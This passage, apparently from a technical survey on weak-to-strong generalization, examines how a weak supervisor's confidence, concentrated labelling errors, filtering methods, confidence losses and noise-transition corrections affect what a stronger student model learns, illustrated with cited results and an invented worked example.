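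AUC depends only on the order of the scores (*Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026). Shen (2026) proves that order-preserving recalibration cannot improve AUC (*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*). A filter that keeps the most confident tenth of the labels would keep the same labels before and after such recalibration.

A low ECE can also hide a strong dependence on difficulty. Suppose the supervisor in the invented example uses only two levels of confidence and, within each group of inputs, is equally accurate at both levels. Out of 10,000 inputs, it assigns 89% confidence to 7,000 easy inputs, 500 hard ones and all 500 that break the shortcut. It assigns 73% confidence to the other 2,000, of which 1,500 are hard.

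| Group | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 96% | −8 points |
| Hard | 77% | 65% | +12 points |
| Shortcut-breaking | 89% | 20% | +69 points |
| All inputs | 86% | 86% | 0 points |

The supervisor is right on about 89% of the inputs at its higher confidence level and 73% at its lower one, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is almost zero. But it is underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on the others, and its AUC is only 0.61.

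### Hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 language models. In the main test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true probability, so the measure of difficulty does not depend on the models' errors. On the hardest version, which used the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest version, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

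Confidence fell as difficulty rose, but not by enough. The researchers fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty. The slope would be 1 if confidence did not change with difficulty, and 0 if confidence fell enough to keep overconfidence from rising. Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 0.94, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family had 0.87. The average was 0.73 for six chat models, including these two, and 0.17 for five models trained to reason step by step.

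A model trained to report calibrated confidence can still be overconfident on difficult or unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained this way that was underconfident on MATH-500, a fairly easy test for it. On a harder mathematics test, its average confidence was 23 points above its accuracy, and on trivia questions outside its training distribution the gap was 52 points. An extra stage of training beforehand reduced the calibration errors to 12 and 31 points.

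Confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well when the questions are hard. Grimbly gave seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly then restricted the English set to its hardest questions, as judged by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. On these questions, the English AUC fell almost to the African-language level.

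Lower accuracy alone did not cause this, because randomly discarding correct English answers also lowers accuracy but leaves the expected AUC unchanged. A likely explanation is that confidence depends in large part on how easy a question is. The AUC for a whole test set can therefore overstate how well confidence separates right from wrong answers among the hard questions, where a weak supervisor makes most of its errors.

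### Unfamiliar data and small models

Early results suggested that pretrained models were fairly well calibrated when the test data resembled the training data. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, finetuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) was about 2 to 3 percentage points on new examples from the same datasets, and 4 to 13 points on other datasets for the same tasks. It was highest on HellaSwag, a set of sentence completions that exploits statistical biases in pretrained models.

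Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, reduced the calibration error on familiar data to about 1 point but left it at 11 to 13 points on HellaSwag. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the gold label 90% probability instead of 100%, reduced the HellaSwag error to 6 points for BERT and 2 for RoBERTa but raised the error on familiar data to between 6 and 10.

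Burns and colleagues used weak supervisors to label new examples from familiar datasets. These labels were typically well calibrated, but a supervisor's labels on unfamiliar tasks may not be well calibrated.

Small models that state their confidence in words do much worse. Shen tested eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The results for one family, Qwen2.5, are typical:

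| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 50 points | 0.52 | 22% | 63 points | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 21 points | 0.49 | 43% | 41 points | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 23 points | 0.55 | 59% | 39 points | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 4 points | 0.58 | 69% | 21 points | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 2 points | 0.66 | 79% | 13 points | 0.63 |

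The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size. Recalibration on 200 labelled questions cut the smallest model's ECE on ARC from 50 points to 2, but its AUC stayed at 0.52, so its confidence was no better at identifying its mistakes.

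A confidence threshold may also fail on a new task. For five of the larger models, Shen chose a threshold on ARC that should have kept the error rate among accepted answers to 20%. On TruthfulQA, the same thresholds gave error rates of 21% to 51%.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured confidence by the probability the model gave to "yes". They also tested several variants of this method. On medical entrance-exam questions, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral was right about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 45%, but Ministral had the higher best AUC, at 0.74 compared with 0.67. On TruthfulQA, Ministral had the lower AUC, at 0.62 compared with 0.71.

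The two studies are compatible. Most of Shen's lowest AUC values came from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which Kapikiran and colleagues did not test. A probability can also carry more information than a round number stated in words. In addition, Kapikiran and colleagues compared the best of nine methods for each model and dataset, which makes every model look somewhat better. Even an AUC of 0.74 means that a wrong answer receives a higher confidence score than a correct one about a quarter of the time.

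### What confidence filtering removes

Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. On both language tasks and chess puzzles, this helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

The invented example suggests why. If a developer drops the 2,000 less confident labels, the error rate falls from 14% to 10.7%. This removes 545 wrong labels, but it also removes 975 correct labels on hard inputs, and the share of hard inputs falls from 20% to 6%. All 400 wrong labels on shortcut-breaking inputs remain, because the supervisor is as confident on those inputs as on easy ones. These wrong labels rise from 29% to 47% of all errors.

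Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tested filtering by confidence on mathematics problems. They had the weak model answer each problem ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. As they raised the confidence required to keep a problem, a larger share of the remaining labels was correct, but the average difficulty of the problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%. The accuracy of the strong model trained on these labels first rose and then fell.

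When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, filtering at a well-chosen threshold raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3% and PGR from 7% to 99%. The published figures imply that the supervisor's accuracy was about 75%, a level at which filtering no longer helped in the 2023 experiments. The difference may come from the stricter filter in those experiments or from the use of repeated answers to measure confidence. Shi and colleagues then had the trained student answer the discarded problems and added its most consistent answers to the training data. This restored much of the data's original difficulty and raised accuracy to 81.5%.

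Filtering changes both the labels and the mix of examples, so these results do not show how much the missing hard examples matter by themselves. Burns and colleagues isolated that effect by training on gold labels and keeping the number of training examples fixed. They rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that classified it correctly, provided every larger model did too. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although small student models got worse once the examples were too hard for them. On chess, models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than models with no puzzle training.

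Researchers still disagree about how much models lose by training only on easy examples. Large models in the same experiments often did well with this training. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that some studies find easy data work almost as well as hard data on hard tests, while others find a clear advantage for hard data.

### Trust functions

A model's internal activations may contain information about correctness that its stated confidence does not. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues are small networks that use the weak supervisor's last-layer activations, at the final token of its answer, to estimate whether the answer is correct. The researchers train a trust function on examples with gold labels, use it to score the supervisor's labels on new data, and train the student on the highest-scoring ones. Purity is the share of the selected labels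 that are correct.

| Task | Supervisor | Training data for the trust function | AUC | ECE | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of knowledge questions | Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | 0.92 | 3 points | 98% |
| OMNI-MATH, competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 0.83 | 11 points | 69% |
| MATH, an easier set | Gemma3-1B | GSM8K | 0.84 | 14 points | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Other puzzles from the same source | 0.91 | 2 points | 95% |

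The first AUC may be too high. It averages values of almost exactly 1 on ARC and OpenBookQA with 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 MMLU questions. MMLU's auxiliary training set is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have been trained on some of the questions it later scored.

A trust function does not carry over to a different kind of task. One trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Training a trust function also requires gold labels. On chess, AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A developer with 50,000 gold labels for the target task could train the student on them directly, so the method is most useful when the gold labels come from an easier or better-studied task of the same format.

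The next table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples from four sources. The correct labels were for randomly chosen examples.

| Task, supervisor and student | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Knowledge, OLMo2-1B to 13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
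| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B to 8B | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Gemma3-1B to Llama3.1-8B | 43.0% | 41.3% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to 4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B to 13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trust filtering usually did better than confidence filtering, and often nearly as well as training on correct labels. On MATH, confidence filtering left the student below the 45.8% it scored without training. On chess, though, confidence filtering did better for one student. Both filters fell far short of correct labels for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 students on chess. On the knowledge questions, trust filtering beat confidence filtering by an average of 2.3 points across eight students. The average advantage was about 1 point on SciQ and SocialIQA, the two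 sets less likely to overlap with the trust function's training data.

The 14-billion-parameter chess student did better with trusted weak labels than with correct ones mainly because of which puzzles the trust function selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, still above the 39.9% it scored when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with official solutions.

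The puzzles selected by trust filtering were easier than average, but this explains little of the method's advantage for large students. With randomly chosen puzzles that had the same spread of difficulty, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 24.8%, close to its 25.4% with trust filtering, but the 14-billion-parameter student scored only 35.9%.

The preference for easy examples was stronger still on OMNI-MATH. The last column below follows from the published accuracy figures.

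| Difficulty | Problems | Selected | Share selected | Selected labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 71% | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 2% | 21% |

Even a perfect filter would select few hard problems if the supervisor rarely solved them. But this filter also made more mistakes on hard problems. Only 10 of the 51 labels it selected from the two hardest groups were correct, so a developer could not rely on a high trust score for a hard problem.

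## What a strong student learns from concentrated errors

Even a good filter leaves some wrong labels in the training data. The student may ignore those labels or learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs. Which happens depends on where the errors fall and whether the student can predict them.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels on each of three language datasets. One set came from a real weak supervisor. They made the other five by flipping gold labels until the share of wrong labels matched the supervisor's.

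| Wrong labels fall on | What the student must learn to repeat them |
|---|---|
| The longest inputs | To reverse its answer on long inputs |
| The shortest inputs | To reverse its answer on short inputs |
| Inputs that a gold-trained strong model gets confidently right | To reverse its answer when it is most sure |
| Inputs that the weak supervisor gets wrong | The supervisor's own habits |
| Inputs on which a gold-trained strong model is least sure | No simple rule, since its own answers there are often wrong |
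| Random inputs | Nothing that it could learn |

PGR varied widely between the six sets. The table lists them in the order of the published chart, and the two ends fit what the researchers saw during training. Students quickly learned to repeat errors on the longest inputs, while those trained on randomly wrong labels often kept improving throughout. The chart uses the same order for all three datasets, so it may not match the PGR ranking on each one.

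The errors in the fifth set are the most concentrated on inputs that the strong model also does poorly on. We expect these errors to do relatively little harm, because a model trained on gold labels is unreliable on those inputs anyway, and every label on the inputs it handles well is correct. In the third set, the errors instead fall on easy inputs, where they contradict what the student could most easily have learned.

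### Errors that the student can predict

A second experiment by Burns and colleagues helps explain why random errors do so little damage. They recorded a mid-sized model's internal activations on science questions and trained linear classifiers on these features. The supervisor classifiers each used between 10 and 1,000 of the features and were about 58% to 85% accurate. The student classifier used all the features, so it could in principle reproduce every answer a supervisor gave.

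Students trained on these labels did little better than their supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes. When the researchers instead flipped gold labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracies, the students were much more accurate than their labels. The researchers also randomly flipped some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student trained on them ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

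The researchers then made imitation trivial by including the weak label in every prompt. The errors were on the same inputs as before, but average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. Knowing where a supervisor errs is therefore not enough to predict what the student will learn.

This result may matter more for human supervisors than for small models. Strong models learn from human writing during pretraining, so they may become very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their main experiments may look too favourable because their student models were not pretrained to imitate small models.

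### Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes

In those main experiments, students imitated some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. It could not have been memorizing individual labels yet, so it must have been learning a pattern in the errors. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on gold labels peaked raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

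The researchers also measured how often the student gave the same answer as the supervisor. For a task with two classes, this agreement has a simple relation to accuracy. If the supervisor's accuracy is w and the student repeats a share m of its mistakes, then

agreement − student accuracy = (1 − w)(2m − 1)

When the supervisor is right, the student is right exactly when it agrees with the supervisor. Agreement and accuracy can therefore differ only on the supervisor's mistakes, where the student agrees on a share m and is right on a share 1 − m. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student repeats 60% of its mistakes, agreement is 6 percentage points higher than accuracy. Agreement is lower than accuracy only if the student corrects more than half of the mistakes.

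Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any labels it receives. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited finetuning data.

A strong student would share some of its weak supervisor's mistakes even without imitating them. In the twelve pairs that Goel and colleagues tested, a strong model trained on gold labels was wrong on about 52% of the inputs that the weak supervisor got wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the two models gave the same answer whenever both were wrong, although the strong model had never seen a weak label. Larger models make fewer errors of their own, so they would share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes even if size had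 no effect on imitation. To tell whether size does affect imitation, researchers would have to compare each student with a gold-trained model of the same size.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues reduced imitation by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for holding to its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

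CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the target. The formula amounts to training on a blend of the weak label and the student's current answer, with the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose α is 0.75, the supervisor gives the positive class a probability of 90%, and the student answers "negative". The blended target for the positive class is 0.25 × 90% = 22.5%, so training pushes the student towards its own answer.

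The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels. It reaches 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The method also sets the cutoff between positive and negative so that half of each batch counts as positive, which suits balanced classes but would need adjusting for unbalanced ones.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly where it was wrong. In a handful of cases, students agreed with the supervisor less often than they were correct, which means they corrected more than half of its mistakes. Small students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. When the prompt contained the weak label, average PGR was still only 4.6%.

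The loss corrects the supervisor's low-confidence errors more easily than its confident ones, and shortcuts tend to produce confident errors. At α = 0.5, if the supervisor gives a wrong answer 60% probability, the target gives that answer only 30%, and the student's answer easily outweighs it. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer 100%, the target is split evenly between the two answers. The loss also strengthens the student's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it doesn't directly help on inputs that the student would misclassify anyway.

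### Which mistakes the student corrects

Goel and colleagues trained their students with this loss and reported accuracy separately for inputs that one or both of the other models got wrong. The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after. The weak supervisor scored 79.2% and the strong model trained on gold labels scored 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%.

| Inputs on which | Share of test inputs | Student's accuracy |
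|---|---|---|
| Only the weak supervisor is wrong | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the gold-trained strong model is wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |

The first row contains the mistakes that a strong model can be expected to correct. The student corrected nearly three quarters of them, which is much better than its PGR suggests. Multiplying the accuracies by the group sizes shows that the two rows contribute about 8.4 points to the student's 82.5%. The other 74.1 points must come from inputs that the two models both got right, which make up 76.3% of the total, or both got wrong. Inputs that both models got right but the student got wrong must therefore make up at least 2.2% of the total. This estimate is rough because the accuracies are averages over tasks and pairs, but it suggests that training on wrong labels also created new errors.

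In the second row, the student was right on 42.2% of the inputs that the gold-trained model missed. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's complementary knowledge, although some of it may be chance. The student sided with the supervisor more often when the supervisor was right (42%) than when it was wrong (28%).

A student's activations may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier with gold labels on the strong model's activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. The same kind of classifier averaged 78% when they first finetuned the model on weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than those of the classifier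 trained on its activations.

### A supervisor that labels only the easy inputs

If a supervisor's errors all fall on hard inputs, a developer who could identify those inputs might leave them out of the student's training data. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy examples with gold labels, so those models had no mistakes to imitate. Their results suggest how well a student would do if the hard inputs were left out.

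For chess, the researchers capped the ratings of training puzzles at values from 800 to 1,300 and tested the models on puzzles of all ratings. Even with low caps, the models generally improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than without training and sometimes slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here because they describe the whole sequence of moves, and the models had to find only the first one.

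For language tasks, an example's difficulty level was the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model. If there are four models, ordered from smallest to largest, and only the second is wrong, the example gets the third model's level. Harder examples generally helped even when every label was correct, so a lack of hard examples can by itself account for part of a student's shortfall.

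The researchers also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and turned these comparisons into ratings. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by these ratings did very well. But the ratings matched other measures of difficulty poorly on some language tasks, partly because GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder. Noisy ratings would leave some hard examples in the easy set and make the result look better than it should.

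### Correct labels on similar inputs

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers one explanation of when a student can correct its supervisor. It starts from the idea that a student tends to give similar inputs the same answer. If a mislabelled input has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that repeats the mistake will also get some of the neighbours wrong.

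They measure this with a number c between 0 and 1. Take any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs in a class, containing a share p of all the correctly labelled ones. Its neighbours must include more than c × p of the mislabelled inputs. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some conditions on how far it departs from the weak labels, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

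Here α is the supervisor's flip rate in that class, which must be below one half. The student's error is also at least α minus its disagreement with the weak labels. Together, the two inequalities imply that the disagreement is at least 0.75cα. If α is 14% and c is 0.8, such a student must disagree with at least 8.4% of the weak labels, even if it is trained to match them.

If c is close to zero, the bound guarantees nothing. This can happen when the errors form a separate region, for example, if a supervisor mislabels nearly all waterbirds on land and the student represents those images as unlike other waterbirds. The student's representation of its inputs determines which ones are neighbours. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly,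 while one that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning improves on it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) applies this theory to inputs that contain an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both. Suppose a supervisor can recognize dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It correctly labels photographs that show both, and a strong student can learn about tails from them. The student may then recognize a dog from its tail alone, although the supervisor's labels on such photographs are unreliable. Only the examples that contain both patterns teach the hard one, and there may be far fewer of them than there are examples in the whole dataset.

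In simulations by Shin and colleagues, students trained on very few such examples did poorly on the hard pattern and sometimes got worse on the easy one. With more of these examples, accuracy rose steeply and then approached that of a model trained on correct labels. Shin and colleagues also propose a method for finding these examples in real data. The method first sets aside inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence, so it could miss errors that the supervisor makes with high confidence.

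Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed the same idea for small image networks. Their supervisor guesses at random on inputs with only the hard pattern, so its error rate is about half the share of such inputs. When data are scarce and the student fits every weak label, it still does well on new inputs if

n × p² × s⁴ / (σ⁴ × d) > a constant

In this formula, n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both patterns, s the strength of the hard pattern, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. If p halves, the student needs four times as many labels. Below a similar threshold, the student's error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only inputs.

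With plenty of data, the student learns both patterns early in training, before it fits the wrong labels. At that point it answers correctly even on mislabeled training examples. In simulations with 20,000 weak labels, its accuracy on new inputs became nearly perfect, then declined as it began to fit the wrong labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, greater capacity and stronger regularization among the existing explanations for students' gains.

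Oh and colleagues also tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits, some of them darkened until they were hard to see.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The rise and fall fit the theory, but each size had only five runs, and only the gain with 1,000 labels is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

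### Errors that the student can represent

Li and Cai reach a related conclusion for linear learners. Some of the supervisor's error has a form that the student can represent and will inherit. The rest has a form that the student cannot represent, so training filters it out. In the simplest case, with squared errors,

student's error = residual error + inherited error

supervisor's error − student's error = filtered error − residual error

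The student's error is its residual error, which it would have even after training on correct labels, plus the error it inherits from its supervisor. This explains how supervisors with the same error of 5 could produce students with errors of 3 and 6. Suppose the residual error is 2 and the supervisor's error is made up of two parts, 4 and 1. If the student filters out the 4, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the 1 instead, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

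Other linear analyses reach the same conclusion. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student copies the supervisor's error one for one in the directions the student has learned and suppresses it elsewhere. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) notes that earlier results linking the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor often assume the student could represent the correct answer exactly.

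These results fit the linear classifiers that could reproduce their supervisors perfectly and gained almost nothing, but they fit large language models less well. A large student can presumably represent almost any mistake that a small model makes, yet larger students repeated fewer of them. The relevant limit for these students may be what they readily learn during a short finetuning run.

A developer cannot tell from weak labels alone whether the student will improve. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in the first situation and lowers it by 3 in the second. A developer needs gold labels, or some other knowledge about the correct answers, to distinguish the two situations.

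### Asking the strong model to improve the labels

A developer could also have the strong model rewrite the weak labels before training on them. In this method, called label refinement, the strong model sees a weak label, or several examples with weak labels, and produces a new answer. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analysed it by assuming that every answer follows some hidden concept, such as a style or a way of solving the problem. The strong model has to infer the right concept from the weak labels:

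share of refined labels following concept k = Σ (correct share of concept j) × P(model infers k | correct concept is j)

The sum runs over all concepts j. If every answer should follow one concept and the model infers it 85% of the time, 15% of the refined labels follow another. Producing more labels in the same way does not lower that share. Refinement works well where a wrong concept would have led to a clearly different weak label, so the remaining errors are again concentrated, this time where the concepts lead to similar labels or where the supervisor has a bias that the strong model does not account for.

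Somerstep and colleagues tested this by having smaller models teach a persona to GPT-4o-mini. Training directly on the smaller models' answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A third method separated GPT-4o-mini's own answers into groups and trained it on the group most like the smaller models' answers. This preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The researchers call this method idealized and doubt it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

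### When concentration helps and when it harms

Concentrating a fixed number of errors in fewer inputs leaves cleaner labels elsewhere but raises the flip rate where the errors fall. If a supervisor has an overall error rate r and all its errors fall within a share g of the inputs, the flip rate there is r/g, which exceeds one half when g is less than 2r. For a supervisor with a 14% error rate, this happens when all its errors fall within less than 28% of the inputs.

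Below that point, a student with enough similar examples can still find the right answer. If the supervisor is guessing there, the student may still learn the hard pattern from other inputs, as in the theory of Shin and colleagues. Errors on inputs that a gold-trained model would also get wrong remain in the finished student, but they need not lower PGR, because the strong ceiling already includes them.

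Above that point, a student that can recognize the group learns the wrong answer for it. In the invented example, the supervisor's error rate is 14% and the gold-trained strong model's is 5.75%. Suppose the student learns whichever label is more common among similar inputs. If the errors were spread evenly, it could match the gold-trained model and reach a PGR of 1. With the concentrated errors, it can still match that model on the easy and hard groups, but it gets every input that breaks the shortcut wrong, while its supervisor got a fifth of them right. Its overall error rate is then 8.75%, which still gives a PGR of 0.64.

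## What a class-averaged correction does to concentrated errors

A student that learns the most common weak label for each kind of input is wrong wherever most of those labels are wrong. Loss correction, a standard remedy for noisy labels, changes the training loss so that a model learns from noisy labels what it would have learned from correct ones. The usual versions apply one transition matrix to every input, so they work as intended only if the flip rate depends on the class alone.

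### Forward and backward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, described two ways to use a known matrix. Forward correction takes the model's probabilities for the true classes and uses the matrix to convert them into probabilities for the weak labels. Training then compares these with the weak labels themselves:

forward loss = −log Σ P(weak label | class j) × model's probability of class j

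The sum runs over the classes. Suppose there are two classes, every label flips with probability 14%, and the model gives an input a 100% probability of being positive. The converted probability of a positive weak label is then 86%, so a negative weak label produces a loss of −log 0.14, or about 2.0, whereas the usual loss would be infinite. The model can therefore keep its prediction at 100% despite an occasional contrary label.

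Backward correction leaves the model's output alone and changes the loss, using the inverse of the matrix. With two classes and a flip rate of r, this gives

backward loss = [(1 − r) × loss on the weak label − r × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2r)

At a flip rate of 14%, the two weights are 1.19 and −0.19. The weighted loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Patrini and colleagues proved that, with the right matrix, a flexible enough model and plenty of data, both corrections lead to the same classifier as correct labels would.

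One test of forward correction used CIFAR-10 with 60% of trucks relabelled as automobiles and four other classes corrupted in a similar way. A 32-layer network scored 90.1% after training on the correct labels and 53.6% after training on the corrupted ones. Forward correction raised the second score to 87.6% with the true matrix and to 77.6% with an estimated one. Each figure comes from a single run.

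Correction worked even though most trucks had the wrong label. No image from another class was ever labelled "truck", so an image that gets this label 40% of the time must be a truck.

### Why an average flip rate does not help

Suppose that every label in a two-class problem flips with the same probability r, below one half. Let q be the true probability that an input is positive and p the probability that its weak label is positive. A positive weak label is either correct or a flipped negative, so

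p = (1 − r)q + r(1 − q)

Solving for q gives the value that a corrected model learns:

q = (p − r) / (1 − 2r)

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the correction does:

q − ½ = (p − ½) / (1 − 2r)

The correction multiplies every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, which is 1.39 when r is 14%, so it doesn't change which class is more probable.

In the invented example, the average flip rate is 14%. The table shows what happens to inputs whose true class is positive, assuming the student can tell the three groups apart and has plenty of weak labels.

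| Group | Share of positive weak labels | Corrected with the average rate of 14% | Corrected with the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.96 | 1.14, clipped to 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Shortcut-breaking | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1 |

On shortcut-breaking inputs, the student gives the wrong class a probability of 80% without correction and 92% with it. Its accuracy doesn't change, but its mistakes become harder to find by looking for low confidence. On hard inputs, the correction moves the student in the right direction but not far enough.

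On easy inputs, backward correction can produce values above 1, which are not probabilities, and the cross-entropy falls without limit as the model's confidence approaches 100%. Forward correction avoids this problem because the model's own output cannot exceed 1.

Flip rates often differ between classes. If positives flip with probability r₁ and negatives with probability r₀, then

q = (p − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

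As long as r₀ and r₁ add up to less than 1, the corrected model answers "positive" when p is above (1 + r₀ − r₁)/2, a threshold that is the same for every input. If the supervisor mislabels 25% of positives and 5% of negatives, the threshold is 40% instead of 50%.

The threshold would have to fall below 20% to correct the shortcut-breaking positives in the example, which make up 250 of every 10,000 inputs. That would also mislabel the 1,000 hard negatives as positive, since 35% of their weak labels are positive. The shortcut-breaking negatives would still be wrong.

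*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* shows the same contrast for more than two classes. Noise spread evenly over the wrong classes does not move the boundaries between classes, while other kinds of noise do.

Correction can still help when it doesn't move the decision boundary, because real datasets are finite, while the derivation above assumes a student with unlimited data. When Patrini and colleagues flipped 20% of CIFAR-100 labels evenly across the other classes, forward correction with the true matrix raised accuracy from 57.9% to 64.0%.

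### Estimating the matrix without gold labels

Developers rarely know the matrix. Patrini and colleagues estimated it from noisy labels alone by assuming that each class has some "perfect examples" that certainly belong to it. They first trained a network to predict the noisy labels. For each class, they then found the input to which the network gave the highest probability of that label, and used the network's predicted probabilities for that input as the class's row of the matrix. In practice, they usually chose an input at the 97th percentile of that probability instead of the highest.

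If errors are concentrated, this method measures the wrong inputs. In the invented example, the perfect examples would all be easy ones, so the estimated flip rate would be 4% instead of 14%. The network's probabilities can also be unreliable. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix* points out that networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident, which distorts any matrix estimated from their outputs.

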